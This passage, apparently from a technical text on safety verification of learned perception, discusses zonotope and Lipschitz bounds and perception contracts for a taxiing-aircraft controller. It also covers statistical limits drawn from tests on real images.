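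The zonotope bounds are guaranteed for every point in the box, but the box does not contain every possible shift of the 32 numbers. The bounds are also much looser than the statistical limit. Their width was typically 16 times the largest deviation that an attack found in the same box after set-based training, and over 500 times after the other three training methods. Huang and colleagues (2026) note that an end-to-end guarantee would need a proved link from camera positions to the box. A Lipschitz bound on the image network could in principle provide this link, but it would have to cover the large ResNet18 and the pixel changes from a moving camera, the two conditions under which such bounds are loosest.

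### Perception contracts

A perception contract lets engineers analyse a controller without modelling how images arise. For each true state, the contract specifies which estimates are acceptable, for example any position within 0.5 metres of the truth. Engineers prove that the controller keeps the vehicle safe as long as every estimate meets the contract, and they check separately that the perception network meets it. The controller proof involves only a few numbers, such as position and heading, so ordinary methods of control theory may be enough. Ma and colleagues describe approximating the perception module in this way as moving the problem from image space to the much smaller state space.

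For the taxiing aircraft, suppose the contract limits the combined error in position and heading to a length of 0.726, in the same units as before. The steering calculation then keeps an aircraft that starts on the centre line within about 0.9 metres of it. The number 0.726 can come from two sources:

contract limit = largest error on clean images + L·ε = 0.5 + 0.226

This is the most natural place to use a Lipschitz bound in an argument about a whole system. The bound covers small pixel disturbances to every clean image, and the contract relates the network's output to the true position, which the bound alone does not do. Lipschitz regularisation reduces the second term, but it increases the first if it also makes the network less accurate.

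The first term is usually the weaker part of the argument. A generator or geometric model can support a proof of it, but only for the images that the model produces. Tests on real images can include fog and glare, but they give only a statistical limit. If 3,000 independent test images all meet the contract, the true rate of violations is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. At 30 images per second, a rate of 0.1% would still mean a violation about every 33 seconds on average. Violations are also likely to come in runs, since the same patch of glare can affect many successive images. A controller proof that tolerates a short run of bad estimates would therefore be more useful than one that requires every estimate to be good.
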